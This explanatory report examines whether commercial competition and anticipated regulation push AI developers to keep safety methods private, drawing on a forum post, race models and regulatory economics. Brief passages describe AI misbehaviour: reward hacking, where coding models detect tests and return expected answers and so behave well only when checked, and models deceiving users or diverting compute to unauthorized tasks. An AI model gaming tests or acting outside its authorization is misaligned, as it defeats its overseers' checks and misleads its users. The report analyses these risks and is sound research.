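# Whether competition and expected regulation lead AI developers to withhold safety methods

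## What counts as withholding a safety method?

Companies that train advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, employ researchers to make those models less likely to cause harm. The researchers publish some of their techniques in full, describe others only in outline, and keep the rest within the company. Rival developers could often apply the same techniques to their own models, so a company's decision not to publish can affect the safety of its rivals' models.

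In *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous author richbc wrote that leading developers keep some safety research internal, a practice richbc called "safety hoarding". The post suggested that the people who decide on publication may gain commercially from withholding this research. If governments passed stricter laws, a developer that could already comply would be well placed to take customers from those that could not. An exclusive safety method would also become more valuable if the public came to care more about safety.

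The idea that competition and expected regulation lead AI developers to withhold safety methods combines a claim about what developers do with a guess about why. After asking current and former employees, richbc was confident that some safety research stays internal but much less confident about the reasons, and thought ordinary causes probably explain most of it. A good paper takes a lot of effort, teams are busy getting the next model out, and researchers don't think many small engineering improvements are worth writing up. Some findings are also dangerous to publish, such as a working trick for getting around a released model's safeguards. We can therefore infer very little from a missing paper beyond the fact that the developer did not publish.

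In this report, a safety method is a technique, tool or procedure that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm, or that detects when it might. A developer withholds a method when it could publish or share it but instead keeps it private, delays its release, or leaves out details others would need to use it. This definition applies whatever the motive, whether the developer fears helping attackers or wants an advantage over competitors.

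### The main kinds of method

Some safety methods change the model itself. The most common is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those rated highly. Other methods work outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. A filter might block a request for bomb-making instructions before the model replies, or block a reply that contains them.

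Developers also test for dangerous behaviour, for instance by checking how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. They use interpretability tools to examine the computations inside a model. Anthropic began using such analysis in 2025 to study, among other things, how aware its models are of their own situation. Finally, developers can mark machine-written text by making the model favour certain words in a pattern too subtle for readers to notice but detectable by software.

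*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, includes all of these in its survey of safeguards. Outsiders can see much more of some than of others. Anyone who runs into a filter knows it exists, though not what examples the developer used to build it. Training is much harder to observe. For example, researchers are working on ways for AI systems to help people judge answers to difficult questions, but according to the report, nobody outside the companies knows how much the most advanced models depend on these methods.

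Training data is an awkward case because a developer can withhold a safety method simply by keeping its data secret. Removing material on biological threats from the data can stop a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, so the choice of data is itself a safety method. But companies usually say little about their training data, for reasons that include protecting intellectual property and competitive advantage.

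### Degrees of disclosure

Publication is not a yes-or-no matter. Another developer's position depends on what exactly comes out, to whom, and when.

| What the developer does | What another developer can do |
|---|---|
| Releases the code and the full recipe | Run the method on its own models and check the results |
| Publishes a paper | Rebuild the method, with effort and some guesswork |
| Reports a result without the recipe | Learn that the problem is soluble, and roughly how well |
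| Shares privately with rivals or a government | Use the method, if it belongs to the arrangement |
| Delays release | Any of the above, but later |
| Releases nothing | Rediscover the method or go without |

Developers could be more open than the top row describes. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to let anyone see roughly what any AI researcher can see and run the same experiments. The group proposes this as part of an arms-control deal between the United States and China. No developer works this way now.

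The third row is the easiest to misjudge, because readers can mistake a long document for an open one. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded in an essay on AI risk that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A reader may learn that a safeguard blocked most attacks without learning how to build it. That still has some value, since a rival that knows a problem can be solved will look harder for the solution.

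Private sharing is harder to assess. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The agreement has no separate category for methods of removing these dangers. Members may still share some methods, since the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions "enhanced safety protocols" among the things they have exchanged. Sharing with governments also emphasizes danger. In the examples that the Frontier Model Forum (2026) gives, a developer briefs an agency on a new capability, an emerging threat or early findings from its own attempts to break a model.

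Developers also work with each other directly. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. According to Lawfare, an earlier joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2025, covered only models that were already public. Private sharing makes withholding harder to measure, because outsiders cannot distinguish a method that three rivals have shared with each other from one that nobody has shared.

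People who find a flaw in important software commonly keep it quiet until the maker has had time to fix it, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the question of whether AI researchers should sometimes delay publication in the same way. It also observed that those who withheld AI results at the time usually did so because of intellectual property, so the commercial motive is not new. The software precedent suits attacks better than defences, because publishing an attack does little harm once the flaw is fixed, whereas a defence is most useful to others straight away. A six-month delay, which Google DeepMind reportedly imposes on some "strategic" papers, is long enough for rivals to release new models without the defence.

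### Defects, unused methods and missing methods

Withholding a safety method is different from hiding a defect, though the two are easy to confuse. One of richbc's precedents is the General Motors ignition switch. The company knew the switch could shut off a car's engine on the road and disable the airbags, but it took about ten years to recall some 2.5 million vehicles. It later paid compensation over 124 deaths. This was very serious concealment, but of a fault in the company's own product. Although customers badly needed to know about the fault, disclosing it would have taught Ford or Toyota little about building a safer car.

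An AI developer that hid its model's tendency to deceive users would be concealing a defect to avoid blame, as General Motors did. A developer that found a way to remove that tendency and kept the technique to itself would be withholding a safety method to preserve an advantage. A law that required developers to disclose defects might not require them to share such techniques. In practice, a developer can withhold a method because it reveals a defect. For example, a developer that invents a method for testing deception will normally have tried it on its own model, and an embarrassing score is a reason not to publish either the test or the result.

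The Ford Pinto, another of richbc's cases, is better described as a failure to use a safety method than as withholding one. Ford's internal tests in the 1970s showed that the fuel tank was likely to leak in a collision above 25 miles per hour. The company had identified cheap remedies, including a plastic baffle costing about a dollar, but built the car without them. In the Fortune article *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reported a similar complaint about AI developers from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who believe that companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally.

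Whether a developer uses a safety method is separate from whether the method is published. Researchers have published a great deal on interpretability, but Bengio and colleagues find that it has seen little use in production systems. A company may also run a filter on every conversation without ever explaining how it works. However, richbc suggests that a developer might hide a method it finds too expensive to run, so that nobody asks why it doesn't run it.

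Some safety methods are missing because nobody has developed them. Exploratory research costs a lot at the start, and much of the benefit may go to rivals who paid nothing, which economists call a spillover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these two features are probably leading companies to do too little exploratory safety research. Counting published papers can't show whether a company is hiding its work on a topic or has done none. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a survey of work that three leading developers published between January 2022 and July 2024, acknowledges that it could not include unpublished research.

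### Safety knowledge as a public good

Spillovers reflect more general properties of goods. Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether an owner can keep others out. Oil is a private good because barrels run out and owners can fence off the field. Fish in the open ocean also run out, but nobody can easily keep other boats away. A satellite network is a club good because members can share it without using it up and can exclude everyone else. A stable climate is a public good because one country's enjoyment of it takes nothing from another's and no country can be excluded.

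Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Safety is a public good in the sense that if powerful AI systems are safe, everyone benefits, including people and companies that paid nothing towards it. A particular safety method fits the definition less neatly. Ten developers can use the same filter design without using it up, but the developer that invented it can keep the other nine from learning how it works, at least for a time. Blomquist and colleagues expect such restrictions to be temporary, because knowledge tends to spread in a field where open papers and open-source code have long been normal. How long the restrictions last matters commercially, because it determines how much lead time a developer has before rivals copy or rediscover its method.

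A developer can use trade secret or patent law to keep others from using a safety method. To keep a method as a trade secret, the developer tells nobody, or only people bound to confidentiality. The protection lasts as long as the secret does, but it doesn't apply against a rival who arrives at the same idea independently. To get a patent, the inventor must publish how the method works, and can then forbid others to use it, generally for up to 20 years from filing. A patented method is therefore disclosed, but others may still need permission to use it. Patents suit some safety methods poorly because a company is unlikely to find out what a competitor does in its own training runs. A developer that releases a method openly gives up the ability to exclude others but still gets credit for the invention.

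Each of these options has a drawback. Open release gets the most use out of an existing method, but it weakens the reward for inventing the next one, because a company can wait for others to pay for the research. Secrecy protects that reward but keeps other developers from using the method. richbc accepts that secrecy might do some good: if careless developers could not borrow safety work, they would have to build their own safety teams, which would understand the techniques better and use up resources that might otherwise go into more powerful models. But this works only if something, such as a law or angry customers, makes them build the teams rather than go without.

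Many safety methods also make models more useful. Researchers developed learning from human feedback to make models behave as people want, and it later helped make chatbots a commercial success. Publishing such a method helps competitors make their products better as well as safer. In this debate, "dual-use research" usually means work that improves both safety and usefulness, though the term also covers work that could help attackers. A developer can have both a respectable reason and a self-interested one for withholding dual-use work, and an observer will struggle to tell which one led to the decision.

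### What is at stake

Withholding a safety method mainly harms the users of other companies' models and anyone else those models hurt. Amodei has described publishing such methods as part of Anthropic's purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that safety innovations, "once published, could be adopted by other companies", so that one developer's research lowers the risk from all of them. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he also wants companies to compete on safety. These aims are compatible if a company gains its advantage by being seen to publish safety methods, but they conflict if the advantage comes from having methods that others lack.

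Withholding a safety method does little harm if rival developers would have ignored it or were a few weeks from finding it themselves. The harm is large when the method is easy to adopt, hard to rediscover and useful against a serious danger. Outsiders can seldom tell whether an unpublished method meets those conditions.

Withholding safety methods also leads to duplicated work. Each developer that cannot read its rivals' results needs its own team for every problem, and spends money and computing power on questions that someone else has already answered. Some repetition is useful, since a second team may catch the first one's mistakes. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that companies should pool safety research and build shared datasets, as far as competition law allows. That argument has grown stronger as safety research has moved from universities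 into companies, a shift that Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. Outside researchers now have to guess what the companies are doing, and will sometimes repeat it. They may also neglect an obvious problem because they wrongly assume a company is already working on it.

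## Why might competition make a developer keep a safety method secret?

A developer that publishes a safety method gives its rivals something they would otherwise have to invent or do without. The cost to the developer depends on how much more customers would have paid for a product with the method than for one without it. This difference is large for some methods and zero for others.

### Methods that also improve the product

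Developers have the clearest commercial reason to keep a safety method secret when it also makes the model better at its job. Coding models, for example, are often trained on programming tasks and rewarded when their code passes automatic tests. A model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, such as by writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers, which researchers call reward hacking. This is a safety problem because a model that has learned to satisfy the check may behave well only when it is being checked. It is also a commercial problem because customers can't use code that works only on the tests.

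A developer with a reliable cure for reward hacking could therefore sell a better coding model until its rivals found one too. richbc gives reward hacking as an example of safety work that a company may not want others to have. A reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* added scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work, as another example. The reader thought it made up a large part of the companies' safety research and was so useful for building stronger models that the companies probably wouldn't want to publish it by default. Rivals might also use published safety research only for commercial gain. For example, a discovery about how a model works internally could help a competitor make its own model faster, and nothing obliges the competitor to use it for safety as well.

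### What business customers pay for

Safety can also be a selling point. A firm that lets an AI agent read its email or make payments needs to know that the agent won't leak data or exceed its instructions. According to richbc, a developer could profit from being seen as "the only safe lab" and would weaken that position by publishing the techniques behind it. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls safety central to Anthropic's brand and warns that failures could damage business customers' trust.

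Those customers need to believe that the product is safe, but they don't need to know how the developer made it safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews research on product safety that suggests why a developer would want to show them its results. The less customers can see of a product's safety, the further a firm's care tends to fall below the level that would be best for society. When products are close substitutes, firms may win customers from each other by being safer, and sometimes spend too much on safety as a result. A good reputation can partly make up for missing information, but less so as competitors multiply or their products become more alike. An AI developer with a safety advantage therefore has good reason to publish its test scores, but much less reason to publish the methods it used to achieve them.

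One of richbc's readers, writing as a potential customer, objected that buyers pay for only some kinds of safety. A company cares whether its supplier's model gives wrong answers or deletes files. But it has no particular reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because the catastrophe would harm the company just as much if another supplier's model caused it.

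In reply, richbc argued that the two kinds of safety are hard to separate. If a model diverts computing power to run unauthorized tasks, that might be a sign that it could one day escape control, but a business would want to stop it anyway, if only because of the cost. According to richbc, even the most single-minded business leaders would probably want to avoid the economic turmoil that would follow if someone deployed a capable model with badly wrong goals.

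The reader accepted the example but not the general point. Each customer bears only a tiny part of the extra risk that its choice of supplier creates, so customers will care too little about that risk, much as companies care too little about their greenhouse gas emissions. The reader also asked what a perfectly unselfish customer would want. Such a customer might favour a developer that researched how to prevent catastrophes, but would have the same reason to favour one that published the research, since other developers could then use it.

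The argument that developers keep safety methods secret because they are selling points seems much weaker for methods that protect people other than the customer. Most business customers get nothing from a filter that stops strangers from using the same model to design a pathogen, and some will find that it blocks their own legitimate questions. A developer would lose few sales by sharing such a filter, though it may have security reasons not to. It also earns little by inventing one. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

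The overlap that richbc described is probably growing, though. The analyst in the Morningstar interview expects failures to do more damage as AI agents gain autonomy and access to real systems, and a customer who has given an agent its passwords has a direct interest in whether the agent follows instructions. Because methods for keeping agents under control have both commercial and public value, keeping them secret would be both the most profitable and the most harmful.

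### Methods that cost too much to use

Some safety methods make a model slower, less useful or more expensive to run. A developer might find, for example, that having a second model check every step of the first model's work prevents most accidents but doubles the cost of each answer. The developer would then have the motive for secrecy that richbc described, because if it published the method, people would ask why it doesn't use it. A competitor with spare computing power could add to the pressure by adopting the method and advertising that it had done so.

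This motive can't be very strong for every method, because companies publish work on methods they hardly use, such as interpretability. But nobody expects a company to run an unfinished research tool on every conversation, so publishing a paper on interpretability doesn't embarrass the company. The motive should be strongest for a method that plainly works, is ready to use and would noticeably cut profits. It should weaken as computing gets cheaper, since a method that doubles costs today may be affordable in a year or two.

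### Reasons to publish

Publishing helps a developer recruit. According to The State of AI, an employee named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and told the Wall Street Journal that the work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. One employee's account is weak evidence, and a reputation for safety does not come only from papers. But researchers can judge a safety team far more easily if they can read its work.

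Researchers also want credit for their discoveries, which can encourage them to publish. The forum essay *Openness norms in AGI development* describes philosopher Remco Heesen's model, in which scientists compete to finish a multi-stage project. After each stage, a scientist can publish to earn credit for it and any earlier unpublished stages, or keep the work secret to get a head start on the next stage. Heesen shows that scientists who care only about credit will publish as they go if early stages earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty as later ones. The essay argues that this condition probably fails for companies building advanced AI, since most of the money comes at the end, when there is a product to sell.

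The condition may still hold for the people who work at those companies. A safety researcher's standing in the field depends on published papers as well as the employer's sales. A company that forbids publication must therefore expect to lose some researchers or pay them more to stay.

A developer may also want its rivals to be safer. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to evaluate plants and share the results among their operators. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) used this as an example of a "shared downside", where one company's failure damages public trust in all of them, which gives them more reason to cooperate on safety. The argument is strongest for serious accidents, because when a rival's chatbot only embarrasses its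 maker, other developers may gain some of its customers.

Finally, a secret may not last long. A former OpenAI employee told richbc that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help companies whose staff live near each other. Employees also change jobs, and teams working on the same problem often arrive at the same answer. But richbc thinks informal talk is unlikely to carry a method as far as developers in China, and competitors may take much longer to rediscover a really novel idea. If a developer keeps an ordinary improvement secret, though, someone else may publish it in a few months.

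### A worked example

These considerations fit into a simple sum. Let *e* be the monthly profit from being the only developer with a method, and *m* the lead time in months. Let *R* be the value of publishing to the firm's reputation and hiring. Let *L* be what the firm would lose from an accident at a rival, and *d* the fall in the probability of that accident if rivals get the method now instead of at the end of the lead time. Withholding pays if

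*e* × *m* > *R* + *L* × *d*

In an example with invented numbers, a fix for reward hacking earns its developer $5 million a month until rivals have their own in six months, so secrecy is worth $30 million. Publishing would bring $20 million in reputation and hiring, and would reduce the chance of a $2 billion loss by one percentage point, which is worth another $20 million. The developer publishes, because the total benefit of $40 million exceeds the value of secrecy.

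The decision is fairly delicate. The table gives the point at which each number would reverse it if the other four stayed the same.

| Quantity | In the example | The firm withholds if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly gain from exclusivity, *e* | $5 million | above about $6.7 million |
| Lead time, *m* | 6 months | above 8 months |
| Reputation and hiring, *R* | $20 million | below $10 million |
| Loss from a rival's accident, *L* | $2 billion | below $1 billion |
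| Fall in the accident's probability, *d* | 0.01 | below 0.005 |

The firm would keep the method secret if its lead time were three months longer, or if the monthly gain from exclusivity, *e*, rose 40% to $7 million. That rise could come from growing sales of coding models or from a coming rule that only this firm could satisfy. For a filter against biological weapons, *e* may be close to zero, in which case the firm would publish unless it had some other reason not to.

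A firm's sales staff can estimate *e* from the contracts it wins and loses, but nobody has a good estimate of *d*. An honest estimate of *d* could easily be off by more than a factor of two, which could be enough to change the decision in this example. A manager who distrusts speculative figures might leave the accident out of the calculation. The firm would then weigh $30 million in favor of withholding against $20 million in favor of publishing, and keep the method secret.

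A firm also has less reason to publish a method if it can gain reputation by announcing the result alone. Suppose a blog post that reports the result but not the method would earn $12 million of the $20 million in reputation. Publishing the method would then add only $8 million, the right side would fall to $28 million, and the firm would do better to announce the result and keep the method secret. The cost of preparing a paper would reduce the right side further.

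The calculation also covers only the firm's own gains and losses. Suppose four developers would each lose $2 billion from the accident, and the lead time is 12 months instead of six. Acting alone, the inventor would gain $60 million from secrecy and $40 million from publication, so it withholds the method. But the lower risk is worth $20 million to each of the four, so publication is worth $100 million to the group once the inventor's reputation is included. Secrecy is worth at most $60 million to the group, and some of that comes out of the other three firms' sales. All four could gain from an agreement to share such methods, if each trusted the others to keep it. People outside the industry have even more at stake. If the accident did them $50 billion of damage, the same one-point reduction in risk would be worth $500 million to them, but no developer would have a commercial reason to count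 that benefit.

### What models of AI races add

Economists and political scientists have built several formal models of competition to develop a dangerous technology. Most deal with how much each competitor spends on safety, which is a separate decision from whether to publish what it learns.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states to develop a technology such as AI. Each side starts with some level of capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance, so a side performs at *x* − *s*. The better performer is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both sides. Each side gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and less than 1 if its rival wins safely.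 The more hostile the two sides are, the less a side gets when its rival wins safely.

In an extension of the model, the loser's caution matters as well. Overall safety is *γ* times the winner's safety level plus (1 − *γ*) times the loser's, where *γ* is called the safety-sharing parameter. The name is a little misleading, because the two sides share responsibility for the outcome but neither can give the other a method. As *γ* falls from 1 to one half, each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution and cuts back. In the simplest case, where neither side knows how capable it is, if a rival's success is worth only a tenth as much as one's own, safety at a *γ* of one half is 55% of its level at 1, as long as neither level is capped at the maximum.

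Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that when losers can also cause disasters, policymakers should discourage the more capable side from shirking on safety, for example by sharing safety knowledge with it. This advice doesn't follow from their model, in which nobody decides whether to share knowledge, though it may still be good advice. The model varies what each side knows about the other's capability, but the sides don't choose what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

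Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Above a critical number, firms race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

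This is another model of investment, but it bears on the shared-accident argument for publishing. In it, a large shared loss isn't enough to make firms careful if each expects the others to carry on regardless. The model also implies that when one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. That gives a cautious developer a reason to show others its safety work, although proof of what it spends might convince them just as well as the methods would. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is less relevant because its two firms choose only how fast to go, and safety research advances at a fixed rate whatever they do.

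None of these models includes customers who choose the safer product, but the one in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does. In it, one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to deal with their customers. The chatbot cuts an agency's costs, but it may also harm the agency by giving someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can then pay for extra safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

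Tsoy found that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from the others. The supplier may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but the fees it bargains for cover only part of that benefit.

The paper therefore supports the idea that business customers will pay for safety, but suggests that the supplier gets only part of the money, which would keep *e* down. It covers the everyday errors that richbc's reader had in mind, but not catastrophic risk. It does not address disclosure, and its main analysis has only one supplier, so there is no rival to keep a method from.

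The other model that *Openness norms in AGI development* describes, by the philosopher Michael Strevens, does include disclosure. Several research groups are trying to make the same discovery, and only the first to make it gets the credit. Each group has some chance of eventually succeeding, but the date is uncertain. Suppose that if two groups both eventually succeed, the first has a 60% chance of finishing before the second. If sharing information brings both groups' dates forward by three months, that chance is still 60%. Sharing also makes each group more likely to succeed at all. Strevens concludes that self-interested scientists should prefer an agreement to share everything over one to share nothing. This result fails when sharing helps one group more than the other, because the group whose odds would worsen has a reason to refuse.

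The essay applies this to AI, arguing that sharing safety work should leave each developer's chance of winning roughly unchanged, so developers that care at all about safety have reason to agree to share it. They would keep capabilities work to themselves, because sharing it could change who wins. The essay concedes that a developer might break the agreement if a safety method would also strengthen a rival's model, and it considers ways to enforce the agreement, such as having each firm publicly state what it has agreed to do.

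That exception may cover much of the commercially valuable safety work. A cure for reward hacking, for example, would also strengthen a rival's model. The argument also assumes that developers care only about who reaches the discovery first. If customers choose between products before then and safety affects their choice, even a method that adds nothing to capability has some exclusive value. In terms of the worked example, the essay takes *e* to be zero for pure safety work, which is reasonable for a filter against biological weapons but much less so for a method that stops an agent from misusing its owner's passwords.

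Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about capabilities. In Gan's model, developers choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Each gains from arriving early, but a catastrophe at any of them wipes out every developer's potential gains. In an illustrative scenario with three developers, racing takes them through the most dangerous period in 18 months, whereas a common limit chosen to maximize their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead of the others, so they would all voluntarily slow to the pace set by that limit.

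Strevens treats each group's effort as fixed, so the only effect of sharing is to bring the discovery sooner. Gan lets developers adjust their effort, and they do less research when sharing means it no longer gives them a lead. But Gan assumes that everyone publishes everything immediately, and doesn't examine whether any one developer would choose to. In practice, as Gan acknowledges, developers publish late and leave things out, which restores part of the incentive to race.

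Gan also notes that publishing safety findings would have different effects, but does not model them. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 25% more productive for every developer, which would lower the probability of catastrophe at the original speed from 75% to 63%. Developers would then raise the share of computing power that goes into capabilities from 50% to 61%, undoing part of the gain. A published safety method could have the same effect, since it would make every developer's safety work more productive. In that case, *d* would be smaller than an engineer would estimate from the method alone, and a developer would have somewhat less reason to publish.

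## Does the prospect of stricter rules favour secrecy or disclosure?

Developers plan for the rules they expect, so a government can change what they do with their safety methods before it passes any law. richbc argues that a developer may keep a method secret so that it will be the only company ready to comply. Another possible motive is to keep regulators from learning that a stricter standard is feasible. If a developer shows that it can block 99% of dangerous requests, a regulator who had planned to require 90% may require 99% instead. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because each improvement becomes the new minimum.

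Expected rules can also encourage disclosure. A developer may want regulators to know what it can do so that they adopt a standard that costs its competitors more than it costs the developer, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Or it may publish its safety work to persuade legislators that companies are already managing the problem and no law is needed. One developer can have all four motives, and their relative strength depends largely on whether it would gain or lose from a strict rule.

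### When the regulator can change its mind

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modelled the conflict between the ratchet effect and raising rivals' costs, using pollution control as the setting. The players are a regulator, who wants the best overall result for firms, customers and people harmed by pollution, and one or more firms that want to maximize profit. They move in this order:

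1. The regulator announces a standard for all firms, such as a 10% cut in emissions per gallon of petrol.
2. Each firm decides how much to spend on research that would make compliance cheaper.
3. The regulator sees what the firms have achieved and may tighten or relax the standard.
4. The firms see the final standard and compete for customers.

If the regulator could bind itself to its original standard, there would be no third step, and a firm would do research whenever the savings justified the cost. But regulators usually can't tie their own hands or those of their successors, so a firm must expect that successful research will bring a tighter standard. Puller works backwards from the last step to find how much research each firm will do. A firm stops at the point where a little more research would bring equal benefits and costs:

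*savings on its own compliance + harm to rivals from a tighter standard = harm to itself from a tighter standard + help to rivals from spillovers + cost of the research*

If a firm's research leads the regulator to tighten the standard, the change can harm both its rivals and the firm itself. The harm to the firm is called the ratchet effect. The firm does more research than it would under a fixed rule if it would profit overall from a slightly tighter standard, and less if it would lose.

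A monopolist has no rivals to harm, so only the ratchet effect applies. Puller calculated an example for one firm and for two identical firms. In the example, the standard is the share of pollution that firms must remove from each unit of output, and the research figures are in the model's own units.

| Market | Regulator's first standard | Final standard | Research per firm | Share of possible welfare gain achieved |
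|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Binding | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm | Open to change | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms | Binding | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | Open to change | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

When the standard is open to change, the monopolist does no research, but the two competitors do almost as much as before. Neither can safely cut back on research, because the other could then move ahead and bring about a standard that hurts its slower rival.

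This result depends on firms being able to keep their discoveries from each other, because a firm can't use a technique to raise its rivals' costs if they have it too. If 40% of each firm's technology spills over to the other, research falls by half, from 0.08 to 0.04. If 80% spills over, research falls to zero, and the regulator settles for a standard of 90%.

The size of a firm's lead also matters. Puller modelled two firms, one with lower compliance costs, and steadily raised the other's costs. When the gap is small, the leader does hardly any research, because the regulator relaxes the standard to keep both firms competing. When the gap is larger, the leader does a lot of research, the regulator sets a very strict standard, and the weaker firm leaves the market. If the weaker firm's costs are higher still, the regulator doesn't regulate at all. Puller cautions that these results depend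 on the equations and numbers chosen, and did not test them against data.

The model is about investment in research rather than disclosure. It assumes the regulator can see everything the firms discover, so a firm that fears a stricter standard can avoid it only by not doing the research. An AI developer can more easily do the research, use as much of it as suits the business, and keep the findings secret.

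In a review of research on environmental rules, *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation*, Hart (2018) describes setting a standard as much like a negotiation, in which an industry has more leverage if compliance looks expensive. Firms therefore have a reason to conceal or distort what they know about its cost. But a competitor can reveal what the industry is able to do. Hart notes that Tesla's electric cars gave regulators a better idea of what they could expect from other carmakers. Fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules is therefore a better reason for secrecy when one AI developer is well ahead than when several have similar methods and any of them might publish.

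### Whether customers pay for the improvement

In Puller's model, customers don't care about the improvement that the regulator requires, but Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, assume that they do. In their model, two firms sell similar products, and one offers higher quality. If that firm can commit to a quality level before the government sets a minimum standard, the government sets a weaker standard than it otherwise would, and society as a whole is worse off.

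An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), explains why firms dislike minimum standards. Such a standard leads both firms to improve their products, charge less and sell more. Society benefits, but the two products become more alike, so the firms compete harder on price and the industry's total profit falls.

This model is also about investment, since the leading firm influences the regulator by committing to sell a particular product. That commitment has to be public, because the regulator can't respond to one it doesn't know about. Lutz and colleagues conclude that voluntary self-regulation may do less good than its public acclaim suggests. They also warn against long delays between passing a law that calls for a standard and setting the standard, since the leading firm can use that time to weaken the standard.

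Comparing the two models suggests that an AI developer with a lead in safety will favour strict rules on some subjects and oppose them on others. Few customers pay for filters against biological weapons, so a strict rule on these filters could raise rivals' costs without removing any of the leader's selling points. But customers do pay for reliable AI agents. A strict minimum for reliability would force rivals to improve, and the leader would lose part of its selling point unless the rivals were unable to comply.

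A developer that hopes to prevent a law altogether has different reasons for openness. Puller cites a study by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett that found evidence, in data on toxic chemical releases, that firms reduce pollution to pre-empt government action. An AI developer with the same aim would want to publicize its good results, but might see no need to explain its methods. However, one careful company can't show that the whole industry is careful, and a bad accident at a rival could lead to a law that covers everyone. Of the four motives, this one gives a developer the best reason to help its competitors, since it needs them to be safe as well.

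### Firms that ask for stricter rules

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta considered too dangerous for the environment. Syngenta had once held the patent on the pesticide and been its only seller. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit*, argues that such behaviour is common and mostly strategic. Once a patent expires, other firms can sell cheap versions of the product. A ban removes those versions, so the original company's newer, patented alternatives face less competition.

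Perlman examined changes made between 1996 and 2015 to American limits on pesticide residue in food, and companies' requests for changes. According to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after Perlman accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. Companies also lobbied for tighter limits on their own less profitable products.

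Disclosure matters because companies know much more about their products than regulators do. In a later book, Perlman argues that innovative firms reveal or withhold scientific information to get the rules they want. Winslett's (2024) review, *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk*, explains that some of these firms will even support precautionary rules, which keep a product off the market if there is too little evidence that it is safe. Under such a rule, a company might get an old product taken off the market just by not supplying the data to defend it. Withholding information can therefore lead to stricter regulation as well as weaker.

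The evidence is uneven across industries. Since 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration has received about 200 requests to decide whether a company had discontinued a drug because of safety or effectiveness problems. According to Winslett, Perlman found only nine cases in which drug companies behaved as the theory predicts, and they got the decision they wanted in three. Perlman suggests that companies hold back because they fear for their reputations. The pattern is much stronger for pesticides, where it is harder to prove what caused an injury. Winslett mainly criticises Perlman's book for not engaging enough with other explanations, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between countries' rules comes from this kind of lobbying.

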